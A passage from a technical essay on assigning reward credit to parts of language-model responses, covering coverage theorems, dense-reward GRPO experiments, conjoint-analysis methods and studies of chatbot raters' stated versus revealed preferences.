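This is surprising because errors at different steps can cancel. A fitted reward could be 1 point too high at one step and 1 point too low at the next and still match every total in the data. A new policy might then take the first step without the second. The proof rules this out when many runs pass through the same state and how they continue depends only on that state. If the summed error varied much between ways of reaching the state, it would also vary between whole runs, and the totals would fit badly. So every way of reaching the state must have about the same summed error, and every continuation must have about the opposite error. That leaves one free number per state, as in potential shaping, and these numbers cancel out of the total for any policy that stays in well-covered states.

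The theorem therefore bounds the error in a policy's expected total reward, not in each step's reward. If r is the true reward and the developer fits r′, the error that the theorem bounds is zero, even though r′ gives a point for the dangerous advice about smell.

A similar result holds for pairwise preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. If totals lie between 0 and V, the expected error in the difference between two responses' totals is at most of the order

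H^1.5 · V · e^(2V) · √(C · ln(N/δ) / n)

where n is now the number of labelled pairs. Raising V from 1 to 3 multiplies V · e^(2V) by 164, so the same guarantee takes about 27,000 times as many labels. Jia and colleagues attribute this exponential growth to the Bradley–Terry model, under which lopsided choices reveal little, rather than to their proof.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data is needed when only each run's total reward is known. For runs of H steps, with each step's reward between 0 and 1, their method needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs to come within ε of the best policy, for a fixed level of coverage. They prove that no method can improve on this dependence on H and ε, and that it is a factor of H larger than when step rewards are observed.

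They also show that the guarantee depends on adding up the rewards. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong option, and earns 1 point only if all 20 are right. A policy that guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts, so nearly every label is 0 and doesn't show which steps were wrong. With a label on each step, a few attempts would reveal the right options. For tasks like this, Ren and Xie prove that any method that learns from a fixed set of totals may need on the order of 2^H runs, even if C is small. An answer that one error can ruin is closer to this case than to one where the rewards add up.

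These results assume a fixed dataset, but developers often collect new labels as the policy changes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that totals or preferences can also be enough in that case, if a single distribution of data could cover every policy under consideration. But in one two-step task it constructs, the number of runs needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with d, the number of reward parameters, while learning from step rewards takes about d²/ε² runs. The paper also shows that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail however many runs the method collects, because the policy may keep returning to places where it learns nothing new.

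### When the state is the whole text so far

For a language model, the state is usually the prompt plus every token so far, and the action is the next token. The last state and the last action together make up the complete response, so the coverage ratio for this pair is

(probability that the new policy writes the response) / (probability that the old policy writes it)

C is the largest ratio over all states and actions, so it is at least as large as the largest ratio for a complete response. It can't be larger, because the probability of reaching an earlier point is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that pass through it, and a ratio of two such sums never exceeds the largest of the individual ratios. State-action coverage therefore equals whole-response coverage, and the exponential saving disappears. Jia and colleagues mention this in one sentence about applying DPO to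 tokens. Their paper doesn't include the derivation here or the consequences below, which extend that sentence.

In the ten-step example, C rises from 1.8 to 357 if the state records every earlier choice, so the guarantee requires about 200 times as many labels. With 50 steps, C would be nearly 6 trillion. The theorem then adds nothing for text, because the same bound holds for a model that scores whole responses without dividing up the score. With either model, the expected error on a new policy's responses is at most √C times the typical (root-mean-square) error on the old ones.

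The saving returns only if different texts share a state. Two solutions that reach 2x = 8 by different routes could share one, because the remaining work is the same. Two answers about chicken could share one if they give the same facts in different words. A developer who merges states assumes that the same next sentence has the same reward after either text, and that the policy would continue both texts the same way.

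This is a weaker version of the conjoint analyst's assumption that a part has the same worth everywhere. Here a part must have the same worth only within each state, so if the state records whether the answer already contains a caution, a second caution can be worth less than the first. If the state records only which of the four parts (the figure, the caution, the source and the filler) the answer already contains, there are just 16 states, and each would recur in many answers. But someone must decide what the state records. If it leaves out whether the storage time was correct, the same state will include both answers where raters like a caution and answers where they dislike one.

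The theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of labels, so a large C doesn't prove that learning from text must take that many. An additive model with four part-worths can be learned from four independent kinds of comparison, however long the answers are, because it reuses the same parts in every answer.

### Advantages and Q-functions

If a developer can have the policy finish partial answers, they can also estimate the value of a step directly. The Q-value of a step is the average total reward from that step on if the policy takes it and then continues as usual. The step's advantage is its Q-value minus the average total reward the policy would earn from the same point. The advantage described earlier compared a step with the best continuation, but here the policy that continues the answer may be a bad one.

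Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards. Under these rewards, each policy's expected total is its true expected total minus that of the policy that supplied the advantages. The amount subtracted is the same for every policy, so the rewards don't change which policy is best.

A small example from the paper shows that Q-values lack this property. Suppose a model can solve a problem by algebra or by trial and error. Choosing a method earns no points. Algebra earns 1 point if the model finishes carefully and 0 if it finishes carelessly, while trial and error earns 2/3 if it finishes carefully and 1/2 if carelessly. The Q-values come from a policy that always chooses algebra and always finishes carelessly.

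| Solution | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Algebra, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Trial and error, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Trial and error, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained on the Q-values would choose trial and error and lose a third of a point. The Q-values count the same half point twice, once when the model chooses the method and again when it finishes, while the advantages count it only once.

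When each step has a deterministic result and the reward comes at the end, as in text generation, a step's advantage is how much it changes the expected final score. Nikulkov's forecasts estimate this quantity, so they are a sound step reward to the extent that they are accurate. The theorem doesn't show that they make training faster.

### Counting the cost of step rewards

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how rewards on parts affect training in 1,668 runs with six small language models. The models solved math problems with numeric answers that a program can check. The baseline was group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and every token in a solution gets the same credit, based on how that solution did compared with the others.

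The main dense reward was an estimate of the advantage. The researchers cut each solution at five points and had the model continue four times from each cut. They estimated the chance of success from each cut as the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, and rewarded each segment by the change in that chance over the segment. They then discarded the continuations, which made up 91 percent of all the tokens the model generated.

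With Qwen2.5-1.5B, training with this dense reward gave accuracy 1.5 points higher than the baseline after the same number of updates. But when both runs generated the same number of tokens, the baseline run made 584 updates and the dense-reward run only 50, and the dense-reward run's accuracy was 14.3 points lower. The table compares the dense reward with versions that need less computation. The last two rows use a critic, a simple model that predicts success from the language model's internal state and needs no continuations.

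| Dense reward | Points ahead of baseline, equal tokens | Points ahead of baseline, equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, final result minus predicted success | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The gaps for rewards from continuations shrink at equal training time because generating text in large batches is faster than training on it. Both critics trail at equal training time because fitting them makes training take almost a quarter longer. In another test with longer solutions, the researchers gave four dense-reward variants as much training time as the baseline. None beat the baseline, and the two closest trailed by 1.1 points.

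These results cover models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the variants are adaptations of published methods. The original VinePPO outperformed GRPO in its paper's experiments, which used nine continuations at every reasoning step and models already fine-tuned for the task. Continuations may therefore be worth the extra compute in other settings, but a comparison at equal numbers of training updates can't show whether they are.

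Singh and colleagues found that computing power was better used for choosing problems. Training on problems the model had about an even chance of solving raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, with the same number of tokens. This resembles utility balance in survey design, since a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. But a baseline with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of these gains.

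#### Does the credit point the right way?

GRPO can only strengthen or weaken whole solutions, whereas a dense reward can also favor one part of a solution over another. Singh and colleagues isolated the component of each update that no weighting of whole solutions could produce. They then measured the cosine between this component and a reference gradient, which uses separate samples to estimate the change to the model that would raise its accuracy fastest. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

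| Source of the credit | Cosine with the reference |
|---|---|
| Continuations | 0.84 |
| Log-ratio of current and reference policy | −0.01 |
| Credit from continuations, shuffled within each solution | −0.01 |

The log-ratio was no more useful than shuffling for dividing credit within a solution. This log-ratio came from a policy being trained on checkable answers, so the result doesn't cover a model trained on preferences with DPO. But it shows that log-ratios don't necessarily carry useful information about the parts.

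Well-placed credit can still harm training. In a related experiment, a large weight on the reward from continuations left accuracy 12.4 points below the baseline after the same number of updates. The credit pointed in the right direction throughout, with cosines of at least 0.97. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model over-optimized the reward, because it drifted much further from the starting model than it did with smaller weights.

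### When token scores don't track success

Some methods give the model extra information about a problem and credit the tokens that this information makes more likely. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, tested such a score with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model. For each solution, another language model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. A token's score was

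ln P(token given the helpful explanation) − ln P(token given the wrong one)

Bayes' rule gives a good reason to try this. If one probability came from all the solutions that will succeed and the other from all those that will fail, their difference would rank tokens by their chance of leading to success. But an explanation is not equivalent to knowing that a solution will succeed, and it also changes which wording, format and numbers the model expects.

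The researchers combined the score with the usual credit for a correct final answer in five ways. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the five models solved between 24.2 and 33.9 percent of problems, compared with 64.2 percent for a model trained only on final answers. The average token score was higher for a correct solution than for an incorrect one 50.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The explanations contained useful information that the token scores did not capture, since a language model judge that read the explanations picked the better solution about 94 percent of the time.

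A one-sided version of the score did better on biology questions with Qwen3-8B, where the extra information was the correct answer. It ranked correct responses above incorrect ones 92 percent of the time with the model's reasoning mode off and 81 percent with it on. Training raised accuracy from 31.5 to 58.3 percent with reasoning off and from 26.3 to 54.3 percent with it on. These gains are measured against the starting model, not against training on final answers alone. The two experiments also differ in subject and training method. Together, the experiments suggest that a developer should check whether the scores separate good responses from bad ones before using the scores for training.

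We can use this check to reject a dense reward, but not to confirm one. In the chicken example, r and r′ would do equally well, because each answer gets the same total from both.

### Sending each reward to its own tokens

Dense credit did help in a study where each response had several separate rewards. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write database queries, with one reward for the right format, one for a query that runs, and one for the correct result. They also trained models to follow instructions with five to thirteen constraints, such as ending with a given phrase, and to call software tools.

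For each reward, their method feeds the response back to the model twice, with and without the information behind that reward, such as the database's error message. It divides half of the reward's credit among the tokens according to how much the model's predictions at each token change, and spreads the other half evenly. The total credit for the response stays the same, so any difference from the baseline comes from where the credit goes.

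With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on database queries changed as follows:

| How the method spreads each reward's credit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Evenly | 71.55% |
| By relevance, separately for each reward | 73.15% |
| By relevance, for all rewards together | 72.56% |
| By the same weights, shuffled within each response | 71.03% |

The gain disappeared when the weights were shuffled, so it depends on their positions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gain was 1.3 points. IFBench tests kinds of constraint that the models had not seen in training. Accuracy on it rose by 2.4 and 3.2 points for two models, more than their average gains of 1.2 and 0.7 points across all the instruction tests. Tool calling improved faster than the baseline but ended close to it.

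The method also made each training step only 10 to 20 percent longer, because it reprocesses existing responses instead of generating new ones. The larger query-writing model passed the baseline's final accuracy at step 60 of 100, so it reached that accuracy in less total time despite the longer steps.

There is also direct evidence that the credit went to sensible parts of the response, because the part that each constraint's checker reads is known. When a response satisfied a constraint on its closing phrase, that phrase made up about 4 percent of the tokens and received about 40 percent of the relevance. Over all satisfied constraints, the part that the checker reads received a share of the relevance nearly three times its share of the tokens.

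### From checkable answers to preferences

All three training studies relied on answers or constraints that a program can check, so their numbers don't carry over to rewards learned from human choices. A reward model makes mistakes that a correct-answer check doesn't, and a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes. Estimating step values from continuations would also take more compute, because a reward model would have to score every continuation.

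The same controls can be applied to chatbots trained on segment rewards. A developer could shuffle the rewards within each response and train a second model on them. If the second model did as well as the first, the gain didn't come from crediting the right segments. The reported benchmark gains for segment rewards don't show whether crediting the right segments helped. A developer could also compare both models with one trained the ordinary way, using the same amount of compute and tuning the learning rate for each.

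The method that assigns each reward to its own tokens is harder to apply to preference labels. It starts with a separate verdict on each attribute and a text that states what the checker looked at. A preference label comes with neither, so there is no such text to add to the prompt or remove from it.

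## Would it be better to ask people about the parts?

A developer who wants to know what led to a rater's choice could ask the rater about attributes, such as how much a named source matters, or about spans, such as which sentence was wrong. For decades, market researchers have compared direct questions with inference from whole profiles, and the answers to direct questions have often predicted preferences about as well.

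### Asking for part-worths directly

Methods that ask people for their part-worths are called self-explicated. Green and Srinivasan, in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, a review from 1990, describe the basic version. A respondent rates the levels of each attribute for desirability, with 10 for the best level and 0 for the worst, then divides 100 points among the attributes according to their importance. Each part-worth is the product of the two numbers. Someone judging answers about chicken might respond like this, with the products divided by 10:

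| Attribute | Importance | Level | Desirability | Part-worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage time | 60 | Correct | 10 | 60 |
| | | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Length | 25 | Medium | 10 | 25 |
| | | Short | 6 | 15 |
| | | Long | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 15 | Named | 10 | 15 |
| | | None | 0 | 0 |

This person values getting a short answer instead of a long one as much as getting a source. But we can't tell from the points alone how often the person would pick one answer over another. Choices from one kind of comparison are enough to convert the points to utility. If answers with a source beat otherwise equal answers 62 percent of the time, the log odds are about 0.5, so a source is worth 0.5 units of utility. Thirty points then equal one unit, and the correct storage time is worth 2 units.

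People can manage direct questions about a long list of attributes, but they start to simplify when they judge whole profiles with many attributes. Green and Srinivasan recommend whole profiles for up to about six attributes, and direct questions or a combination of methods for ten or more.

Direct answers can mislead. The question "How important is length?" is ambiguous unless the rater knows which lengths are possible. Someone thinking of the responses they usually see may call length unimportant, but call it crucial if the choice is between one word and ten pages. Srinivasan's remedy was to define importance as the value of moving from an attribute's worst level to its best. People may also hide motives that seem unflattering. In one study that Green and Srinivasan cite, MBA students ranked salary sixth when asked directly, but conjoint analysis put it first.

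People who divide points among attributes can count overlapping ones twice. A car buyer might give points to both gas mileage and economy for the same advantage, but notice the overlap when judging a whole car. Chatbot raters could do the same with "accurate" and "trustworthy". Raters also can't show, by dividing points, that a caution helps only when it appears beside a correct figure.

### Which questions predict choices better?

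Some methods combine direct questions about the parts with judgments of wholes. In hybrid conjoint analysis, each respondent answers direct questions and then judges only a few whole profiles, typically three to nine. Different respondents see different profiles, and a regression on their pooled judgments corrects the direct answers for the group. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), the program whose questions Hauser and Toubia found could bias the estimates, also starts with direct questions, but then uses paired comparisons to correct each person's answers separately.

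Researchers usually test such methods on judgments that they held back from the estimation. Green and Srinivasan collected these results:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct questions and traditional conjoint analysis | Conjoint analysis better in three studies, direct questions in two, no significant difference in one |
| Hybrid and direct questions | Hybrid better in six of seven cases |
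| Hybrid and whole profiles | Profiles better in five of seven cases |
| ACA and whole profiles | Profiles slightly better in both studies |
| ACA and direct questions | Direct questions better in the one study |

They concluded that direct questions predict roughly as well as traditional conjoint analysis. Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2007), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, add that conjoint analysis seems to be popular partly because people presume it is superior, although studies have frequently failed to find that it is. Direct questions also take less time and money.

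The format of the direct questions matters too. People who rate the importance of each attribute separately can easily call everything important, but dividing 100 points among a dozen attributes is hard. In *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences*, Srinivasan and Netzer (2007) had people divide points between two attributes at a time, and a computer chose the most informative pair for each person. In a study of digital cameras with twelve attributes, this method correctly predicted 35 to 52 percent more top choices than three others: ACA, the traditional self-explicated method, and an adaptive method that compares profiles. The traditional self-explicated method also relies on direct questions, so asking directly can't by itself explain the gain.

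Neither method is probably better in every case. The simulations in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* suggest that adaptive comparisons of profiles are most promising when people compare profiles more accurately than they say how important each attribute is. Which task people do more accurately may well depend on the subject, and a camera's attributes are much more concrete than a chatbot's.

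### Stated priorities and ratings of chatbot answers

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison for chatbots. It analyzes PRISM, in which 1,396 people stated their priorities and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. To state their priorities, people rated the importance of seven attributes from 0 to 100. Most people rated nearly everything as important. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89 and good writing 87, and the lowest average was 54, for reflecting the user's own values. Chen and colleagues therefore measured each priority relative to the same person's other priorities.

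Each participant then held several conversations, usually six. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis compares only answers to the same prompt:

rating = conversation constant + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation constant accounts for everything the answers to a prompt have in common, including the topic and how generous the rater is. The weight on length therefore depends on whether people rated longer answers above shorter ones to the same prompt. This weight is still an association, because nobody assigned the lengths at random and longer answers may contain more useful information.

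Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text. Seven were proxies for the attributes in the survey. The proxy for factual and informative answers, for example, was the number of figures and capitalized words per hundred words. The survey hadn't asked about the other five features. The table gives the change in rating when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Survey attribute it stands for | Change in rating (points) |
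|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | +0.05 |

The model and its position on the screen explained 19.5 percent of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven proxies raised this to 22.6 percent, and adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1 percent. So the five features that nobody was asked about were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the seven proxies were.

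#### Three measures of the same attribute

People might reward what they say they value even if a word count fails to detect it. Chen and colleagues therefore measured each attribute in three ways:

- **Text proxy:** one feature designed to match the survey question.
- **Lens composite:** a mix of all twelve features, weighted to predict how well participants said a response did on the attribute.
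- **Model profile:** other participants' average opinion of how well the model that wrote the response did on the attribute.

They then tested whether people who gave an attribute a higher priority also rewarded it more. In separate tests of each measure, a priority one standard deviation higher raised the reward for the attribute by 0.08 rating points with text proxies (indistinguishable from zero), 0.42 with lens composites and 0.93 with model profiles. When they paired priorities with the profiles for the wrong attributes, the average fell to −0.06, so people weren't simply rewarding models that were good at everything.

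A researcher with only the text proxies might have concluded that people don't know what they want. But some of the profiles' advantage may come from averaging over many people and responses, which reduces noise. The profiles also can't be used to score an individual answer, because every answer from the same model gets the same profile.

#### Requests about length

Some participants also wrote comments asking for shorter or longer answers. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. The pattern held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. By extrapolation, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length a weight of about zero. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable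 information about this weight. These estimates are rough because the software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of the requests a human reader would have found.

None of this personal information helped much in predicting which answers people would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8 percent of pairs in the right order. The table shows how much each addition to the model changed that figure.

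| Change to the pooled model | Accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, with text features | −0.23 |
| Add stated priorities, with model profiles | +0.02 |
| Add written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add demographics and experience | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

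People's tastes differ. On a scale where the average weight on length is 0.23, the standard deviation between people is 0.17, so if the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of people prefer shorter answers. But six conversations are too few to identify those people, a problem that hierarchical models of individuals face. When Chen and colleagues estimated each feature weight separately from each half of a person's conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

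These results are less encouraging than the camera study's, and the questions may explain part of the difference. The PRISM survey asked about abstract attributes without giving levels and never made participants trade one off against another. Requests about length were concrete and tracked the matching weight better. A developer could ask people to choose between a 50-word and a 200-word answer, for example, or to divide points between brevity and sources. The PRISM data also come from late 2023, when the models were much weaker and the study capped the length of their answers.

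When stated and fitted weights disagree, it isn't obvious which to trust. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. If they were right, the fitted weight on length partly reflects how much they value information; otherwise, it partly reflects a mistake they might not want a chatbot to exploit. A developer should use the fitted weight to predict ratings in either case, but needs to know which explanation is correct to train a chatbot.

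### Marking the spans

Raters can also label the text itself. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had annotators mark the faulty passages in answers to factual questions and classify each fault, for example as irrelevant or factually wrong. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault and used the weighted sum of the models' scores to train a language model. Labeling the steps of mathematical solutions is a similar idea, and models trained on such labels were the best at finding errors on ProcessBench.

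Labels on individual spans give direct evidence about the value of each part, which comparisons of whole responses leave uncertain. If raters mark "If it smells fine, it is still safe" as dangerous, a model that credits this sentence for the answer's success no longer fits the data. But labeling every sentence of two ten-sentence answers takes twenty judgments instead of one, and some may require raters to check facts that they wouldn't check for a quick overall choice.

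Raters can misjudge a span if they see it out of context. "Refrigerate it within two hours" looks useful alone, even if it already appears twice in the answer. Showing the whole answer fixes this but can introduce halo effects. Raters also need a rule for contradictions. If one sentence gives a storage time of three days and another gives four, a rater could mark either. An answer that never gives the storage time has no span to mark, so omissions need a label on the whole response. Wu and colleagues had a separate category for missing information.

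### Rating the attributes of a response

Ratings of attributes avoid the problem of omissions, because a rater can give an answer a low score for completeness. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM from such ratings. It works in two stages:

1. A linear regression predicts ratings on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from a language model's internal representation of a response.
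2. A small network reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the score is the weighted sum of the predicted ratings. The researchers fit this network to whole-response comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

This is close to hybrid conjoint analysis. Ratings determine how much of each attribute a response has, and choices determine how much weight each attribute gets. The weights depend on the prompt, so safety can matter more for a question about medicines than for one about algebra.

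ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. The ordinary reward model that supplied its internal representations scored 83.6. ArmoRM's first stage took little compute to train because it kept that model fixed, but it depended on ratings from eight datasets that other people had already paid for.

Most of the ratings were correlated with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others until the correlation disappeared on a reference dataset. If helpfulness and verbosity have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, the correction subtracts half of the verbosity rating from the helpfulness rating. This removes any unearned bonus for length, but also some deserved credit when a longer answer really is more helpful. We can't tell from the correlation alone how much of each it removes.

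A list of attributes can also leave out something that matters. ArmoRM's score depends on the response only through 19 predicted ratings. If raters value humor and no rating captures it, the score either misses humor or counts it under an attribute that tends to accompany it. The PRISM survey had this problem with length, which none of its seven attributes captured.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) later examined what reward models learn without such a list. In *Probing Preference Representations*, they froze existing reward models and trained simple classifiers to recognize six attributes from the models' internal representations. With representations from one 2-billion-parameter reward model, a classifier could tell harmful from harmless responses only 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for an ordinary language model of similar size. They conclude that reward models often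 do poorly at capturing several attributes at once. Their test required about 10,000 to 15,000 labeled examples per attribute. It shows whether a reward model contains information about an attribute, but not whether the model's score depends on that information.

Some attributes can be measured without raters. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four computed features along with the text: length, toxicity, signs of refusal, and similarity to the prompt. On HH-RLHF, the best model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.84, a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the features, no model scored above 0.74. The weights on these features are easy to inspect, but they are not complete part-worths because the network also takes the text as input. It could still reward length after a developer set the explicit weight on length to zero.

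### Asking for reasons

A written critique lets raters mention whatever they noticed, without being limited to a list of attributes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) used critiques to train generative reward models, which write an assessment of two responses before naming the better one. Because there are only two possible verdicts, such a model can easily pick the right response for the wrong reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26 percent of the cases where it picked the right response, compared with 44 percent for a smaller reward model.

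The researchers gave the model a bonus during training if it picked the right response and the main points of its critique matched those in a human critique. This improved its accuracy on new comparisons. But another language model had to judge whether the critiques matched, and it was right on 42 of 49 examples the researchers had checked by hand.

A model trained on human critiques may learn what people noticed and thought worth mentioning, but miss features that affected them without their knowledge. In PRISM, the reasons people gave for a choice were closely associated with how well they thought the response did on the attribute in question, but only weakly with its measured length or formatting.

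### Anchoring many choices with a few labels

Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues used them for only part of the data. They trained a second model on the examples with critiques to predict the training reward for examples that had only a preference label, and kept updating it as the main model's critiques changed. The result was comparable to training with human critiques on all the data.

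Labels on parts can be combined with choices in the same way. In an earlier example, three kinds of comparison left the part-worths of the figure, caution, source and filler at

(2 + t, 1 + t, 0.5, −0.5 + t)

where t could be any number. If raters say directly that the filler is worth −0.5, t must be 0, and all four part-worths are settled. A direct rating of the source would have been wasted, because the comparisons had already determined its value. A developer should therefore work out what the comparisons leave open before deciding which parts to ask about.

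Since both kinds of data contain errors, the developer can fit them together by minimizing

−(sum of ln P(observed choice)) + λ × (sum of (fitted worth − rated worth)²)

where λ is larger if the ratings are more reliable. This assumes that the ratings and the utilities have the same unit, which the developer can arrange as in the example with 30 points. When comparisons are plentiful, they largely determine whatever they can determine, and the ratings settle the rest. Suppose raters who see the parts out of context rate every one of them 0.5 too low. The fitted values of the figure, the caution and the filler will then all be 0.5 too low, but the differences between them will be correct, and so will the value of the source.

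Ratings can also remove the ambiguity between prompts, if raters use the same scale consistently for answers about chicken and answers about tax.

Potential shaping is harder to remove. When responses had two sentences and two options for each, the comparisons left three of the six rewards undetermined. Direct labels on both opening sentences and one closing sentence would settle all six. With ten sentences and two options for each, there are 2,046 rewards, and the comparisons leave 1,023 values free to vary, one for each unfinished text. Real responses leave vastly more, so a few labels can help only if the model applies them to similar sentences elsewhere. For example, it might learn from a label on "If it smells fine, it is still safe" to penalize similar advice about fish. To test this, the developer would need to keep some span labels out of training, because the model can fit comparisons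 between whole responses equally well whether or not it generalizes correctly.

The wording of the question determines what the labels mean. A rater who scores a premise and its conclusion must decide how to divide the extra value they have together. If the developer instead asks how much worse the answer would be without each sentence, the rater will count that extra value twice. A model that treats those labels as rewards that add up could not match both the labels and the choices between whole responses.
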